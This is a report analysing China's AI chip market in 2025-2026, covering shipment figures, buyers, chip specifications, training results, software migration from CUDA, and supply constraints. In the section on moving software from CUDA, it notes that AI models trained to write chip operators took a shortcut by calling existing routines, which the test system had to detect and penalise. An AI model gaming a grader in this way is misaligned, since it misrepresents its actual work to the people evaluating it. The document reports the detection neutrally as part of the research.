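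*2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026) also gives IDC's figures by type of card. GPU shipments fell 26% in the first half of 2026, to 991,000, while shipments of other accelerators rose almost 80%, to 1.016 million, overtaking GPUs for the first time. Nvidia accounted for the whole decline in GPUs. Without its cards, GPU shipments rose from roughly 130,000 to 313,000. The 313,000 includes cards from AMD and Hygon as well as most of the newly listed companies, so it doesn't show how much each company gained.

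IDC expects total shipments to grow 19% and GPU shipments to fall 9% in 2026. To reach that total, about 2.75 million cards would have to ship in the second half, over a third more than in the first. IDC made the forecast before Nvidia stopped shipping its US-approved chips to China in November, so the fall in GPU shipments may be larger.

### What a count of cards hides

IDC counts a weak card and a powerful one equally. An H200 does 6.7 times as much arithmetic as an H20, by the score that US export rules use. If all 678,000 Nvidia cards in the first half of 2026 had been H20s, about 101,000 H200s could have done the same amount of arithmetic. According to 凤凰网, IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's share, or whether the B200 and B300 were among them. The US doesn't allow sales of those two to China, so any in the count probably arrived illegally.

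Revenue per card gives a rough idea of how much Chinese cards differ. Cambricon's 2025 revenue was about 56,000 yuan for each card IDC counted. Iluvatar CoreX earned 923 million yuan from its GPUs that year, or about 19,000 yuan a card. Cambricon's average card was probably much more powerful, though a better bargaining position could explain some of the gap.

The counts are also uncertain. MetaX sold 33,600 of its C-series GPUs in 2025, about half as many cards as IDC's percentage implies. IDC may have included MetaX's other products, or its estimate may be too high.

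DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* counts only "high-end" cloud accelerators, and forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million of them in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, compared with IDC's figure of 1.65 million for Chinese cards of all kinds. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to supply more than half of the Chinese total.

TrendForce (2026) expects domestic chips to take nearly 90% of China's high-end market in 2026. That forecast depends on few of Nvidia's H200s reaching China, and in August TrendForce said deliveries were still very uncertain. The forecast is compatible with IDC's figure of 34% for Nvidia if most of the Nvidia cards IDC counted were too weak to qualify as high-end.

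Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that his company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls (quoted in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). He uses the figure to argue against the controls, and he did not say how he measured it. Still, IDC's numbers clearly show that Nvidia has lost a lot of business.

### The main groups of buyers

Local governments and state-owned companies build computing centres and rent out capacity to businesses, universities and public bodies. In 2025 Beijing began a new round of spending on AI infrastructure, and local governments sped up work on these centres. Khaleej Times says many of the projects came with implicit directives to "buy Chinese", so these buyers may choose a Chinese chip even when a foreign one is faster.

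China's three large telecom operators are also state-owned. Huawei has sold them network equipment for decades, and its Ascend chips make up more than 95% of the domestic AI chips in their clusters, according to the summary published with Caixin's *Moore Threads Projects 2025 Revenue to More Than Triple* (2026). To sell to these operators, a newcomer has to displace Huawei, so a ban on Nvidia alone doesn't help it much.

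Internet companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu buy chips for their own products and to rent out through their cloud businesses. They can measure what each chip costs them per answer, and their engineers can adapt software to it. Chinese suppliers had little success with these companies until about 2024 because the companies preferred Nvidia's performance and software.

AI developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu buy or rent large clusters to train models, and they have the hardest time switching from CUDA. Moore Threads sells to model developers, and a cluster of 10,000 of its S5000 cards already trains very large models, according to 上海证券报's *筹谋十万卡国产算力！京东云拟采购摩尔线程GPU* (2026). Cloud products brought in 97.5% of Moore Threads' revenue in the first half of 2026, so its graphics cards for ordinary computers contributed little.

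The same chips can be sold more than once before they reach a user. A server maker may buy cards from Moore Threads and sell complete machines to a state-backed centre, which rents them to an AI developer. The chipmaker's accounts then show the server maker as the customer, although the centre chose the chips and the developer uses them. It is therefore hard to tell from published accounts how much demand comes from the state.

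### Dependence on a few customers

Cambricon earned 79% of its 2024 revenue from one unnamed customer and about 95% from its top five, according to its annual report. The top five customers accounted for about 98% of 2024 revenue at Moore Threads and about 71% at MetaX, according to their prospectuses. Losing a single customer could wipe out most of a year's growth at companies like these.

Enflame is the chipmaker most closely tied to a customer that is also a shareholder. Its prospectus shows that Tencent and its affiliates owned about a fifth of the company. Tencent accounted for about 38% of Enflame's revenue in 2024 and 72% in the first nine months of 2025, including purchases by server makers on Tencent's behalf.

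Tencent's orders are evidence that Enflame's chips work, because Tencent would lose far more from slow or unreliable answers in a major service than it would gain by helping an investment. The orders are weaker evidence that Enflame could win the same business elsewhere, since Tencent benefits from any rise in Enflame's value and could help shape the chips to its own needs. Competing internet companies may also hesitate to depend on a supplier that Tencent partly owns.

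Iluvatar CoreX has a broader customer base. By the end of 2025 it had served more than 340 customers on over 1,000 projects, many of them in finance, healthcare and transport. Its revenue from 2022 to 2025 averages about 6 million yuan per customer. Moore Threads won a single cluster order in March 2026 worth more than a hundred times that amount. Having many small customers reduces the risk of a sudden loss of revenue, but each one needs sales staff and technical support.

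### The JD Cloud cluster

On 9 September 2026, JD Cloud, the cloud business of the online retailer JD.com, announced a plan to build a cluster of 100,000 Moore Threads GPUs. It intends to use the cluster to train and run its JoyAI models, develop AI for robots and rent computing power to other companies. JD Cloud's president, Cao Peng, said it chose Moore Threads for its training chips and its experience in delivering large clusters.

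The cluster would be a breakthrough for Moore Threads if JD Cloud builds it. It would use as many cards as Cambricon shipped in the first half of 2026. At Cambricon's average price of 56,000 yuan a card, the cards would cost 5.6 billion yuan, more than Moore Threads' revenue over its latest four quarters. The actual price could be quite different, since neither JD Cloud nor Moore Threads has published one.

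In the announcement that Yicai carried in September, the companies described the cluster as planned (拟, "plans to") and gave no contract value, first-phase card count or delivery date. Shanghai Securities News still described it as planned in late October, in its report on Moore Threads' third-quarter results.

The 660 million yuan order from March was much more definite, because Moore Threads had secured a contract, according to DIGITIMES's *Chinese GPU maker Moore Threads wins US$91 million AI cluster order*. Shanghai's disclosure rules let investors check progress on the JD plan. A STAR Market company must promptly disclose an ordinary sales contract worth over 100 million yuan and at least half of the previous year's revenue. For Moore Threads, the threshold is now about 750 million yuan. An order for all 100,000 cards would almost certainly exceed this, but JD Cloud could split its purchases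 into smaller contracts.

JD Cloud may already have some of Moore Threads' cards. *共建十万卡集群*, a post on the investment blog 价值事务所 (2026), reported that JD Cloud had worked with Moore Threads and other partners on a domestic cluster of 10,000 cards. The blog is a weak source, and with other partners involved, it is unclear how many of the cards came from Moore Threads.

Both companies face practical obstacles. Moore Threads is still developing the networking and software for a cluster of 100,000 cards, ten times the size of those it has put into service. Caixin's *JD.com Unveils AI Logistics Push With 100,000-Chip Cluster, Millions of Robots* (2026) reported that JD.com was dealing with its first quarterly fall in revenue when it announced the plan. JD.com could build the cluster in stages as money and chips become available.

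JD Cloud's motives are mixed too. Cao emphasised performance and reliability, but the announcement also cited a new plan from the industry ministry. The plan calls for clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 cards and more work on adapting software to domestic chips. JD Cloud also could not have counted on getting 100,000 H200s, because Beijing was allowing in only small numbers.

### What buyers did when they could get Nvidia's chips

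Chinese AI developers have usually trained their leading models on Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips, not money.

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips after officials encouraged it to. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, the training runs kept failing even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Ascend for inference. This is one company's experience with one generation of chips, but it is consistent with training being harder than inference because thousands of processors have to keep working together.

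Some developers have trained models successfully on Chinese chips. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, used Huawei hardware for its large language models, and Zhipu did the same for an image model it released in January 2026. Both companies are on the US Entity List and had much less choice than their competitors, so their use of Huawei hardware doesn't show that developers prefer domestic chips.

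Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, estimated in a 2025 paper that training a model on one trillion tokens would cost 6.35 million yuan on high-performance hardware and 5.1 million on cheaper, less powerful chips. Bloomberg reported that the cheaper hardware included Chinese chips. The 20% saving is significant, though Ant also had to pay engineers to adapt the software.

Other companies went abroad to use Nvidia's chips. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres. These were farther from the companies' engineers, and there was a risk that Washington would change the rules, as it did a year later. Alibaba's decision is especially strong evidence that Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's chips, because it owns T-Head and could have given its own chips priority.

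Orders for the H200 are the strongest sign of what private buyers wanted. Reuters reported on 31 December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million for 2026, which is more cards than all Chinese suppliers shipped in 2025. The number may overstate demand, since buyers who expect rationing have reason to order more than they need. But even half as many H200s would have provided more computing power than several million H20s.

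Chinese buyers don't want every chip Nvidia makes. In September 2025 Reuters reported weak interest in the RTX Pro 6000D, a reduced version for China that cost about 50,000 yuan. Some large companies had tested it and decided it was too expensive for its performance. Official pressure may have contributed, but their complaint suggests that Nvidia's name and software weren't enough to sell them a chip they considered poor value.

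ByteDance chose Cambricon's chips when it wasn't yet short of legal Nvidia chips for inference, though it may have wanted a second supplier in case of new export controls. It evaluated domestic chips in October 2024, before the US restricted the H20, and its engineers were impressed by how stable Cambricon's chips were and how easy their software was to use, according to Caixin's summary. ByteDance then used the chips to select search advertisements and run its Doubao chatbot.

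### Is demand for domestic chips imposed?

Shipment figures give some support to the view that Chinese chipmakers owe most of their sales to the US and Chinese governments. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 cards, while those of all other suppliers rose by about 640,000. Nvidia's competitors therefore grew mainly by replacing it, while Washington and Beijing were both restricting its sales. TrendForce also credits government encouragement for much of the gain it expects in 2026.

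The opposite view is that domestic chips now win inference work on price. Enflame's chairman makes this argument, and Moore Threads says its S5000 has lower inference costs than foreign alternatives. Neither is a neutral judge. But inference is a business where a slower chip can be the better purchase, because a customer can compare chips by what each answer costs:

cost per token = hourly cost of hardware, electricity and upkeep ÷ tokens produced per hour

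Reuters put the price of an H200 at about US$27,000, or 190,000 yuan. Cambricon's average card brought in about 56,000 yuan, or about 30% as much. It would therefore need to produce at least 30% as many tokens as an H200 to match it on purchase price per token. The threshold rises when running costs are included, because a buyer with slower cards needs more of them, along with more servers, electricity and networking. Cheap power from provincial governments lowers the threshold, so even a purchase made on price can depend partly on policy.

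Each explanation fits some customers better than others. Policy largely decides what state-funded computing centres buy and probably strongly influences telecom operators. Internet companies have chosen to buy domestic chips for inference, though the shortage of Nvidia chips has led them to buy more. For the most demanding training, Chinese developers have gone to considerable trouble to keep using Nvidia chips. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) described the same division in July.

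These preferences can change. A company that has converted its software to run on Cambricon or Ascend chips has already done the main work of leaving CUDA. If Nvidia's better chips became freely available again, it could keep its domestic chips for inference and buy Nvidia's for training. The longer the restrictions last, the more customers will have converted their software, including some who did so only because they had to.

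## How good are the chips?

The better Chinese AI chips can train and run large models, but each is much slower than Nvidia's newest products. Most have at most about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200, while Huawei's Ascend 910C has about four-fifths. Developers have trained models on Chinese chips with results almost identical to those from Nvidia hardware. The speed and cost of this training are less clear, because the chips' makers supply most of the speed figures and independent tests are rare.

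### The four main measurements

Engineers measure a chip's arithmetic speed in trillions of operations a second (TFLOPS), and the speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's H100 reaches 990 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and about twice that on 8-bit numbers. Some makers also quote "sparse" speeds, which apply only when the chip can skip half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. The speeds below are "dense" speeds, which don't depend on skipping.

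Memory size limits how much of a model fits on one chip. The chip has to hold its share of the weights and some working data for every conversation in progress. Memory bandwidth is how much data the chip can read from memory each second.

Link speed matters when a model is too large for one chip or a developer wants to train it on many. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster in which each Nvidia GPU exchanges data with the 71 others in its rack at 1.8 terabytes a second, or 900 gigabytes in each direction. Between racks, each GPU can send only 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) a second, so the links inside the rack are about 18 times as fast. Developers therefore try to keep the chips that communicate most in the same rack.

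### Why memory bandwidth limits text generation

Because a chip has to read all the weights for each new token, the limit with one user and one chip is

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second from memory, so it can produce at most 69 tokens a second with a model of 70 billion one-byte weights. The limit is 57 for the H20, which reads 4 terabytes a second, and 23 for Moore Threads' MTT S5000, which reads 1.6 terabytes a second.

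The S5000's arithmetic speed would allow far more. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, and the chip can do 1,000 trillion a second, enough for about 7,100 tokens a second. With a single user, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Serving many users at once reduces this waste. The S5000 would need about 310 simultaneous users before arithmetic became the limit, compared with 37 for the H20. But the weights leave only 10 gigabytes of the S5000's memory for all those users' conversations. Operators usually have to spread such a model over several chips, so the speed of the links between them matters too.

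Arithmetic speed is usually the limit when a chip reads a user's prompt, because it can process thousands of the prompt's tokens together. The S5000 should therefore be better than the H20 at reading long prompts, and the H20 should often be better at writing the answers.

### The chips on paper

The table gives arithmetic speed for 16-bit numbers, in trillions of operations a second. Link speeds count both directions. A dash means no reliable figure is available.

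| Chip | Arithmetic speed | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads MTT S5000 | about 500 | 80 | 1.6 | 784 |
| MetaX C550 | about 280 | 64 | – | – |
| Biren 166 | – | – | – | – |
| Iluvatar CoreX TianGai 150 | – | 64 | – | – |
| Kunlunxin P800 | 345 | – | – | – |
| T-Head Zhenwu 810E | 123 | 96 | – | 700 |
| Hygon K100 | 196 | 64 | 0.9 | 128 |
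| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 | 128 | 3.2 | 784 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 2,250 | 192 | 8.0 | 1,800 |
| Nvidia Rubin | – | 288 | 22 | 3,600 |

Almost all these figures come from the makers, including Nvidia. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) cites Nvidia's data sheet for the H200's memory, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the B200's memory and link speeds. The K100's figures appear in *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), a report by developers who trained an image model on the chip. The C550's arithmetic speed is calculated from a training test described below.

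Moore Threads advertises up to 1,000 trillion operations a second for the S5000, according to TrendForce. That is probably the speed at 8 bits, the lowest precision the chip supports, which would mean about 500 trillion at 16 bits. The H200 would then be about twice as fast, since it reaches 989 trillion at 16 bits, even though that number is close to the S5000's advertised figure.

Biren's chips are hard to rank against others. In 2022 the company presented the BR100 with a 16-bit speed of 1,024 trillion operations a second. That figure doesn't apply to the Biren 166, which joins two smaller BR106 processors in one package.

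Reports differ slightly on how T-Head's Zhenwu 810E compares with Nvidia's chips. *T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip* (Chen, 2026) says it performs better than the A800 and about as well as the H20, while Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils New AI Chip to Rival Nvidia’s China Offerings* (2026) places its hardware between the two. The A800 does about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. *Piccolo* (2026), a report on models trained with the 810E, uses a peak of 123 trillion for T-Head's chip. If that figure is right, the 810E has more memory and faster links between chips than the A800 but only two-fifths of its arithmetic speed. It would then resemble the H20 and suit inference better than training.

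Huawei's 910C comes closest to the H200, with 81% of its arithmetic speed and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth. The 910B and 910C still use the core design of the original Ascend 910, according to *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025), and Huawei puts two processors in each 910C package. Nvidia's B200 is already well over twice as fast as the H200.

### What developers have trained

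The table lists published results from training on Chinese chips. Some of these models use only part of their weights for each token, which reduces the computation.

| Model | Weights | Chips | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain | 7 billion and 76 billion | Hundreds of MetaX C550s | 23.4% utilisation for the smaller model |
| Qianfan-VL | 3 billion to 70 billion | More than 5,000 Kunlunxin P800s | Over 90% scaling efficiency |
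| RoboBrain 2.5 | 8 billion | About 1,000 Moore Threads GPUs | Final error within 0.62% of an Nvidia run |
| Moore Threads' DeepSeek test | 236 billion | 10,000 MTT S5000s | Over 40% utilisation |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion | About 6,000 Huawei Ascends | 30% utilisation |
| JuZhou 1.0 | – | 224 Hygon K100s | Completed image model |
| Piccolo | 0.8 billion to 27 billion | T-Head Zhenwu 810Es | About 600 short runs |

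The fullest account concerns MetaX. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) converted an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family into two new ones that handle long texts more efficiently. They used about 150 billion tokens, roughly 2% of what training from scratch usually takes. Most of the team worked at Chinese research institutes and universities, but two worked at MetaX.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful work:

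utilisation ≈ 6 × weights × tokens per second per chip ÷ peak speed

Each C550 processed 1,558 tokens a second while training the smaller model, at a utilisation of 23.4%. Pan and colleagues measured 25.8% on Nvidia's A800 with the work divided in the same way. Utilisation is a share of each chip's own peak speed. The MetaX figures imply a peak of about 280 trillion operations a second for the C550, against 312 trillion for the A800, so the C550 did about 81% as much work per second. The C550 test ran eight copies of the model, each divided into four stages, which suggests that it used only 32 chips. It therefore provides little evidence of how efficiently hundreds of them work together.

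Pan and colleagues also ran the finished 7-billion-weight model on MetaX's C550 and Nvidia's A100. The C550 reached 77% of the A100's speed on inputs of 1,024 tokens and 93% on inputs of 16,384. It was about 6% faster on the model's ordinary layers but took 24% to 55% longer on linear attention, a newer technique for handling long texts. So MetaX had tuned its software well for common calculations but less well for unusual ones, and it can improve that software without a new chip.

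One training run continued uninterrupted for more than two weeks. But chips also ran out of memory or deadlocked, waiting for one another indefinitely. The team fixed these problems by making the chips synchronise after exchanging data. They also had to use old versions of PyTorch and of Triton, a language for writing GPU routines, with cautious settings that slowed the chips down. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), which describes the team's next models, mentions that the original work needed customised training software and operator libraries for MetaX chips.

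Two weeks without a stop is more impressive on a large cluster. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 500 has a failure about every three and a half days, and a cluster of 10,000 has one every four or five hours. A developer using 10,000 chips therefore needs software that quickly replaces the faulty chip and resumes from a recent copy of the model.

### Larger clusters

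Baidu has trained models on more than 5,000 of Kunlunxin's P800 chips, using 3 trillion tokens of data. *Qianfan-VL* (2025) reports scaling efficiency above 90%, meaning that speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips. This measure doesn't show how fast each chip is. The P800 has separate circuits for communication and for multiplying grids of numbers, so it can do both at once. Baidu used this to cut the time for some large operations by 40%. Baidu started from existing Llama and Qwen models, so this wasn't a test of training a language model from scratch.

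The best evidence that Moore Threads' chips calculate correctly comes from *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026), a report on a model for robots. Its developers trained one version on Nvidia GPUs and another on a Moore Threads cluster of about a thousand. Small differences in how chips round numbers can build up over a long training run, but the final errors differed by no more than 0.62%, and both versions averaged 75.82 on the same set of tests. The Moore Threads version was slightly better on some tests and slightly worse on others. These results don't show whether training took longer on the Moore Threads cluster.

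Moore Threads reports a similar result at ten times the scale. Its *MTT S5000* product page gives a difference of 0.6% from an Nvidia-class cluster over the first 30,000 steps of training a 236-billion-weight DeepSeek model. The company also claims utilisation above 60% for Llama3-70B, a smaller model from Meta. Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. The Moore Threads figure may be right, but high utilisation is easier to reach on a chip with slower arithmetic, because the memory and links have less trouble keeping up. A chip capable of 500 trillion operations a second does 300 trillion useful ones at 60% utilisation, while an H100 at 40% does nearly 400 trillion.

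The largest model in the table is Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion weights. Huawei's engineers reported in 2025 that they had trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilisation. That shows large-scale training on Chinese chips is possible, at least when the chipmaker's own staff run it. DeepSeek's reported failures on Ascend suggest that customers find it harder.

The smaller projects provide less evidence. *Piccolo* used about 6,300 chip-hours on T-Head's processors across some 600 runs, or about ten chip-hours each. Its figure for total computation assumes that the chips ran at peak speed, so it can't be used to judge their utilisation. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* found that communication between servers slowed training. The developers dealt with this partly by using InfiniBand, a type of network whose main supplier is Nvidia, so a data centre that replaces Nvidia's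 GPUs may still use its networking equipment.

Clusters of Nvidia's newest chips are much faster. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes using 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days of initial training, and later about 10,500 for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. Each GB300 has a 16-bit peak of about 2,500 trillion operations a second, so the initial cluster had about nine times the combined peak speed of Baidu's 5,000 P800s and three times that of 10,000 S5000s. JD Cloud's planned cluster of 100,000 Moore Threads GPUs would have about three times the peak speed of that initial GB300 cluster if it used S5000s, but making use of that speed would require software that could keep 16 times as many chips working together.

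### How well do they serve models?

Moore Threads says each S5000 can read at least 4,000 prompt tokens a second and write at least 1,000, based on a test of 48 chips serving many requests at once. Huawei's engineers reported 6,688 and 1,943 for each Ascend 910C in 2025, using DeepSeek-R1. Huawei's chips also met a stricter limit on the delay between a user's tokens, which was less than 50 milliseconds, compared with up to 100 in the Moore Threads test. The models, software and prompts may have differed, so the comparison is only rough.

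The comparisons with Nvidia on the S5000 page are harder to use. Moore Threads says the chip processes long prompts 2.5 times as fast as "leading international flagship products", which it doesn't name. Its footnotes describe three reference chips whose speed and memory match the H100, H20 and A100. A 2.5-fold lead over the H20 would be unsurprising, since the S5000 has about 3.4 times its 8-bit arithmetic speed, but the same lead over the H100 would be very surprising. Moore Threads also reports that the S5000 generates video at 64% to 79% of a flagship's speed, and runs a program for predicting how drugs bind to proteins at 8.1 times the speed. The 8.1-fold lead probably depends largely on which rival chip was used or how well the program was tuned for each chip.

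*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), an independent account, is less flattering to Huawei's chips. It describes moving two services from Nvidia to Ascend. One used a language model to judge other models' answers, and the other tested models on medical images. A server with 16 Ascend 910 cards had enough memory and link speed on paper, but moving the software was "far from a recompile". The team ran into many failures and hard limits, which they attributed to the chip, its compiler, its library of operators and Huawei's additions to the serving software, rather than to their own models. Ascend is among the most mature alternatives to CUDA, so users of newer platforms will probably have at least as much trouble.

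Few tests compare chips from many makers under the same conditions. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Intel, Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq. The best choice depended on the size of the model, the length of the text and the number of requests served together. Three of the alternatives to GPUs used 10% to 60% more power than GPUs while idle. A similar study of Chinese chips would be far more useful than another list of peak speeds.

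In 2022, Biren entered an earlier chip, the BR104, in MLPerf, the industry's main shared benchmark. The language model in that test had about 340 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in the models customers run now.

### Moving software from CUDA

Each chipmaker has its own replacement for CUDA. Moore Threads has MUSA, MetaX has MXMACA, Biren has BIRENSUPA, Huawei has CANN and Cambricon has BANG. Each replacement includes a compiler, ready-made operators and software for communication between chips. Most also have versions of PyTorch and vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. A developer who works only in PyTorch may need to change very little.

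Custom CUDA code takes more work. Moore Threads' MUSIFY tool finds CUDA commands in a program and converts them to MUSA, which the company says cuts weeks of work to hours. According to Pan and colleagues, MetaX's approach first redirects CUDA calls to MetaX's own software. Engineers then measure which operations are slow, rewrite those for the chip and its fast on-chip memory, and replace standard routines with ones from MetaX's libraries. MetaX's compiler can turn code written in Triton directly into instructions for the chip.

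Converted code still needs tuning. Moore Threads advertises migration at "near-zero cost", but *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu et al., 2026), a paper by its own researchers, describes the manual work of moving and tuning new operators as a major challenge for platforms such as MUSA, CANN and BANG.

Cheng and colleagues propose having AI write the operators. They trained models of 9 billion and 27 billion weights on Moore Threads GPUs to write them for both CUDA and MUSA. The models wrote code, a testing system compiled and ran it, and the results guided further training. Early versions almost never wrote some basic operators correctly, especially variants of convolution, a common operation in image models. The models also tended to call existing PyTorch routines instead of writing their own code, so the testing system had to detect and penalise this. The finished 27-billion-weight model beat Anthropic's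 Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at writing correct and fast operators.

If AI can write good operators for any chip, CUDA's large library becomes a smaller advantage. That would help all of Nvidia's competitors, though the same tools also improve code for Nvidia's own chips. The tools wouldn't solve how to keep thousands of chips working together, which depends on much more than individual operators.

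Developer numbers are a poor measure of a platform's strength. The count of more than 800,000 that Global Times reported for Moore Threads probably includes many students. The company's training academy alone had attracted 450,000 developers across more than 200 schools by the spring of 2026, according to Yicai's *Hard-Tech AI Leaders Post Earnings Beat*. Students may use MUSA at work later but don't yet bring in orders.

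### What does release-day support show?

Chinese chipmakers often announce support for a new model on the day it comes out, which they call "Day-0" adaptation. This means the chip can load the weights, has a working version of every operator and can produce sensible answers. For a very large model, it also means the software can divide the work among chips. Moore Threads had to do all of this for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot with 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, the weights would fill the memory of 18 S5000s.

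Such support is useful because a customer who has to wait months for each new model will buy Nvidia's chips if possible. Zhou Yuan, Moore Threads' operating chief, gave a stronger example, saying that customers announced they had adapted DeepSeek V4 before the company had done so itself, Yicai reported. If customers can do this without the chipmaker's engineers, that is evidence that the software works outside the laboratory.

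But an announcement that a chip can run a model doesn't show how fast the model runs, what each answer costs or whether the service stays up under heavy use. Nor does it show that the chip can train models, since the developer may have trained the model entirely on Nvidia hardware. The chipmaker may also have received the model before its release. A buyer would learn more from test results a month later that included the number of chips, tokens per second, waiting times and electricity use.

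### The next designs

Moore Threads presented its next architecture, Huagang, in December 2025, along with two chips based on it, Lushan for graphics and Huashan for AI. On 1 December 2026 its chairman, Zhang Jianzhong, said he expected to launch a Huagang-based GPU before the end of the year, 杨 reported.

The first one is likely to be Lushan. According to 杨, the company had already said in September that it expected to launch Lushan at the end of 2026 and would announce a sale date later. It plans to reveal more on 29 December at its developer conference, as reported in One Percent Lows' *Moore Threads teases Lushan GPU with largest consumer VRAM capacity* (2026). The card will have up to 64 gigabytes of memory, according to TechSpot's *Moore Threads teases gaming GPU with up to 64GB of VRAM* (2026). That is enough to run a fairly large language model on a desktop computer. But Lushan won't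 replace the S5000 in data centres, so a December launch would meet Zhang's promise without giving cloud customers a better AI chip.

Moore Threads claims that Huagang does 50% more computing per unit of chip area and is ten times as energy-efficient. If both gains applied to the same work, a chip of the same size would do one and a half times as much with 15% of the power. The company more likely measured the two gains on different tasks. It also promises that Lushan will have 64 times the AI performance of its older S80 and S90 graphics cards, One Percent Lows reported.

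Moore Threads' past progress is a better guide. Its previous data-centre card, the MTT S4000, came out in December 2023 with 48 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 768 gigabytes a second, according to TechPowerUp's *Moore Threads Launches MTT S4000 48 GB GPU for AI Training/Inference* (2023). The S5000, which reached large-scale sales about two years later, has 1.7 times the memory and twice the bandwidth. Nvidia doubled memory and raised bandwidth more than fourfold between the H200, in 2024, and Rubin, which it scheduled for the second half of 2026.

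Chinese designers can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. In July 2026 Moore Threads demonstrated the MTT C256, which links 256 GPUs in two racks so that any two GPUs can exchange data directly (TechNode, *Moore Threads packs 256 GPUs into its MTT C256 system*, 2026). If the GPUs were S5000s, the system would have about 70% of the peak 16-bit speed of a single Nvidia rack with 72 GB300s. But the extra chips raise running costs, and any of them can fail. Zhou said Moore Threads would soon launch chips built from several smaller pieces in one package, partly because China has limited access to advanced manufacturing.

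Huawei has published the most detailed plans. In September 2025 it promised the Ascend 950DT for the end of 2026, the 960 for the end of 2027 and the 970 for the end of 2028. It expects the 960 to perform 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about the same as the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. The 960 is more competitive in memory bandwidth. Its planned 9.6 terabytes a second is slightly more than that of the B200, which Nvidia announced in 2024, but less than half that of Nvidia's Rubin chip. These figures would put Huawei about five years behind Nvidia in arithmetic and three in memory bandwidth when the 960 arrives.

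Other chipmakers have promised more with less detail. Iluvatar CoreX said in January 2026 that it would overtake Nvidia's Blackwell that year and Rubin in 2027. Kunlunxin planned to release the M100, an inference chip, in 2026 and the M300, for both training and inference, in 2027. Nvidia aims to release a new data-centre product every year, with Rubin Ultra planned for 2027 and its Feynman architecture for 2028. A Chinese company that launches a chip equal to Rubin in 2027 would therefore still be about a year behind. Iluvatar CoreX would also be trying to catch up with a 2026 research budget of little more than 1 billion yuan, if it keeps spending at its first-half rate.

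## Can China make enough of these chips?

China can't yet make enough AI chips for its own companies. The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, to produce about 1.5 million in 2026. Together, those chips would have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcest part, followed by capacity on the few Chinese production lines that can make advanced processors. The foundry company SMIC expects factory capacity to stay very tight until at least the middle of 2028 (张, 2026, *中芯国际赵海军：AI算力供不应求，2027年半导体代工产能将非常紧缺*). Money from shareholders can help one designer get a larger share of the chip supply, but it adds little to the total in the short term.

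### What a designer depends on

Even a company that owns a chip's entire design can't move it to another foundry without changing the layout. Each foundry gives its customers a process design kit, a set of rules and measurements for its own production line, and engineers draw the chip's layout to fit it. Kits from different foundries aren't interchangeable. In *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (郑, 2026), a product director at a Shenzhen chip company says that a designer moving from a foreign foundry to a Chinese one must change the layout, wait for a trial batch and have customers test the result. This often takes months. The designer also has to pay for new masks, the stencils that a foundry uses to project circuits onto wafers.

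The table lists what designers and their manufacturers need from other companies.

| Input | Main foreign suppliers | Main restriction | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced manufacturing | TSMC, Samsung | US licence or prior classification for advanced designs | SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | US licence since December 2024 | CXMT, XMC |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE | Packaging firms must screen for restricted chips | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |
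| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | US licence for companies on the Entity List | Empyrean |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | US, Dutch and Japanese limits on advanced machines | Naura, AMEC, SMEE |

### Losing access to TSMC

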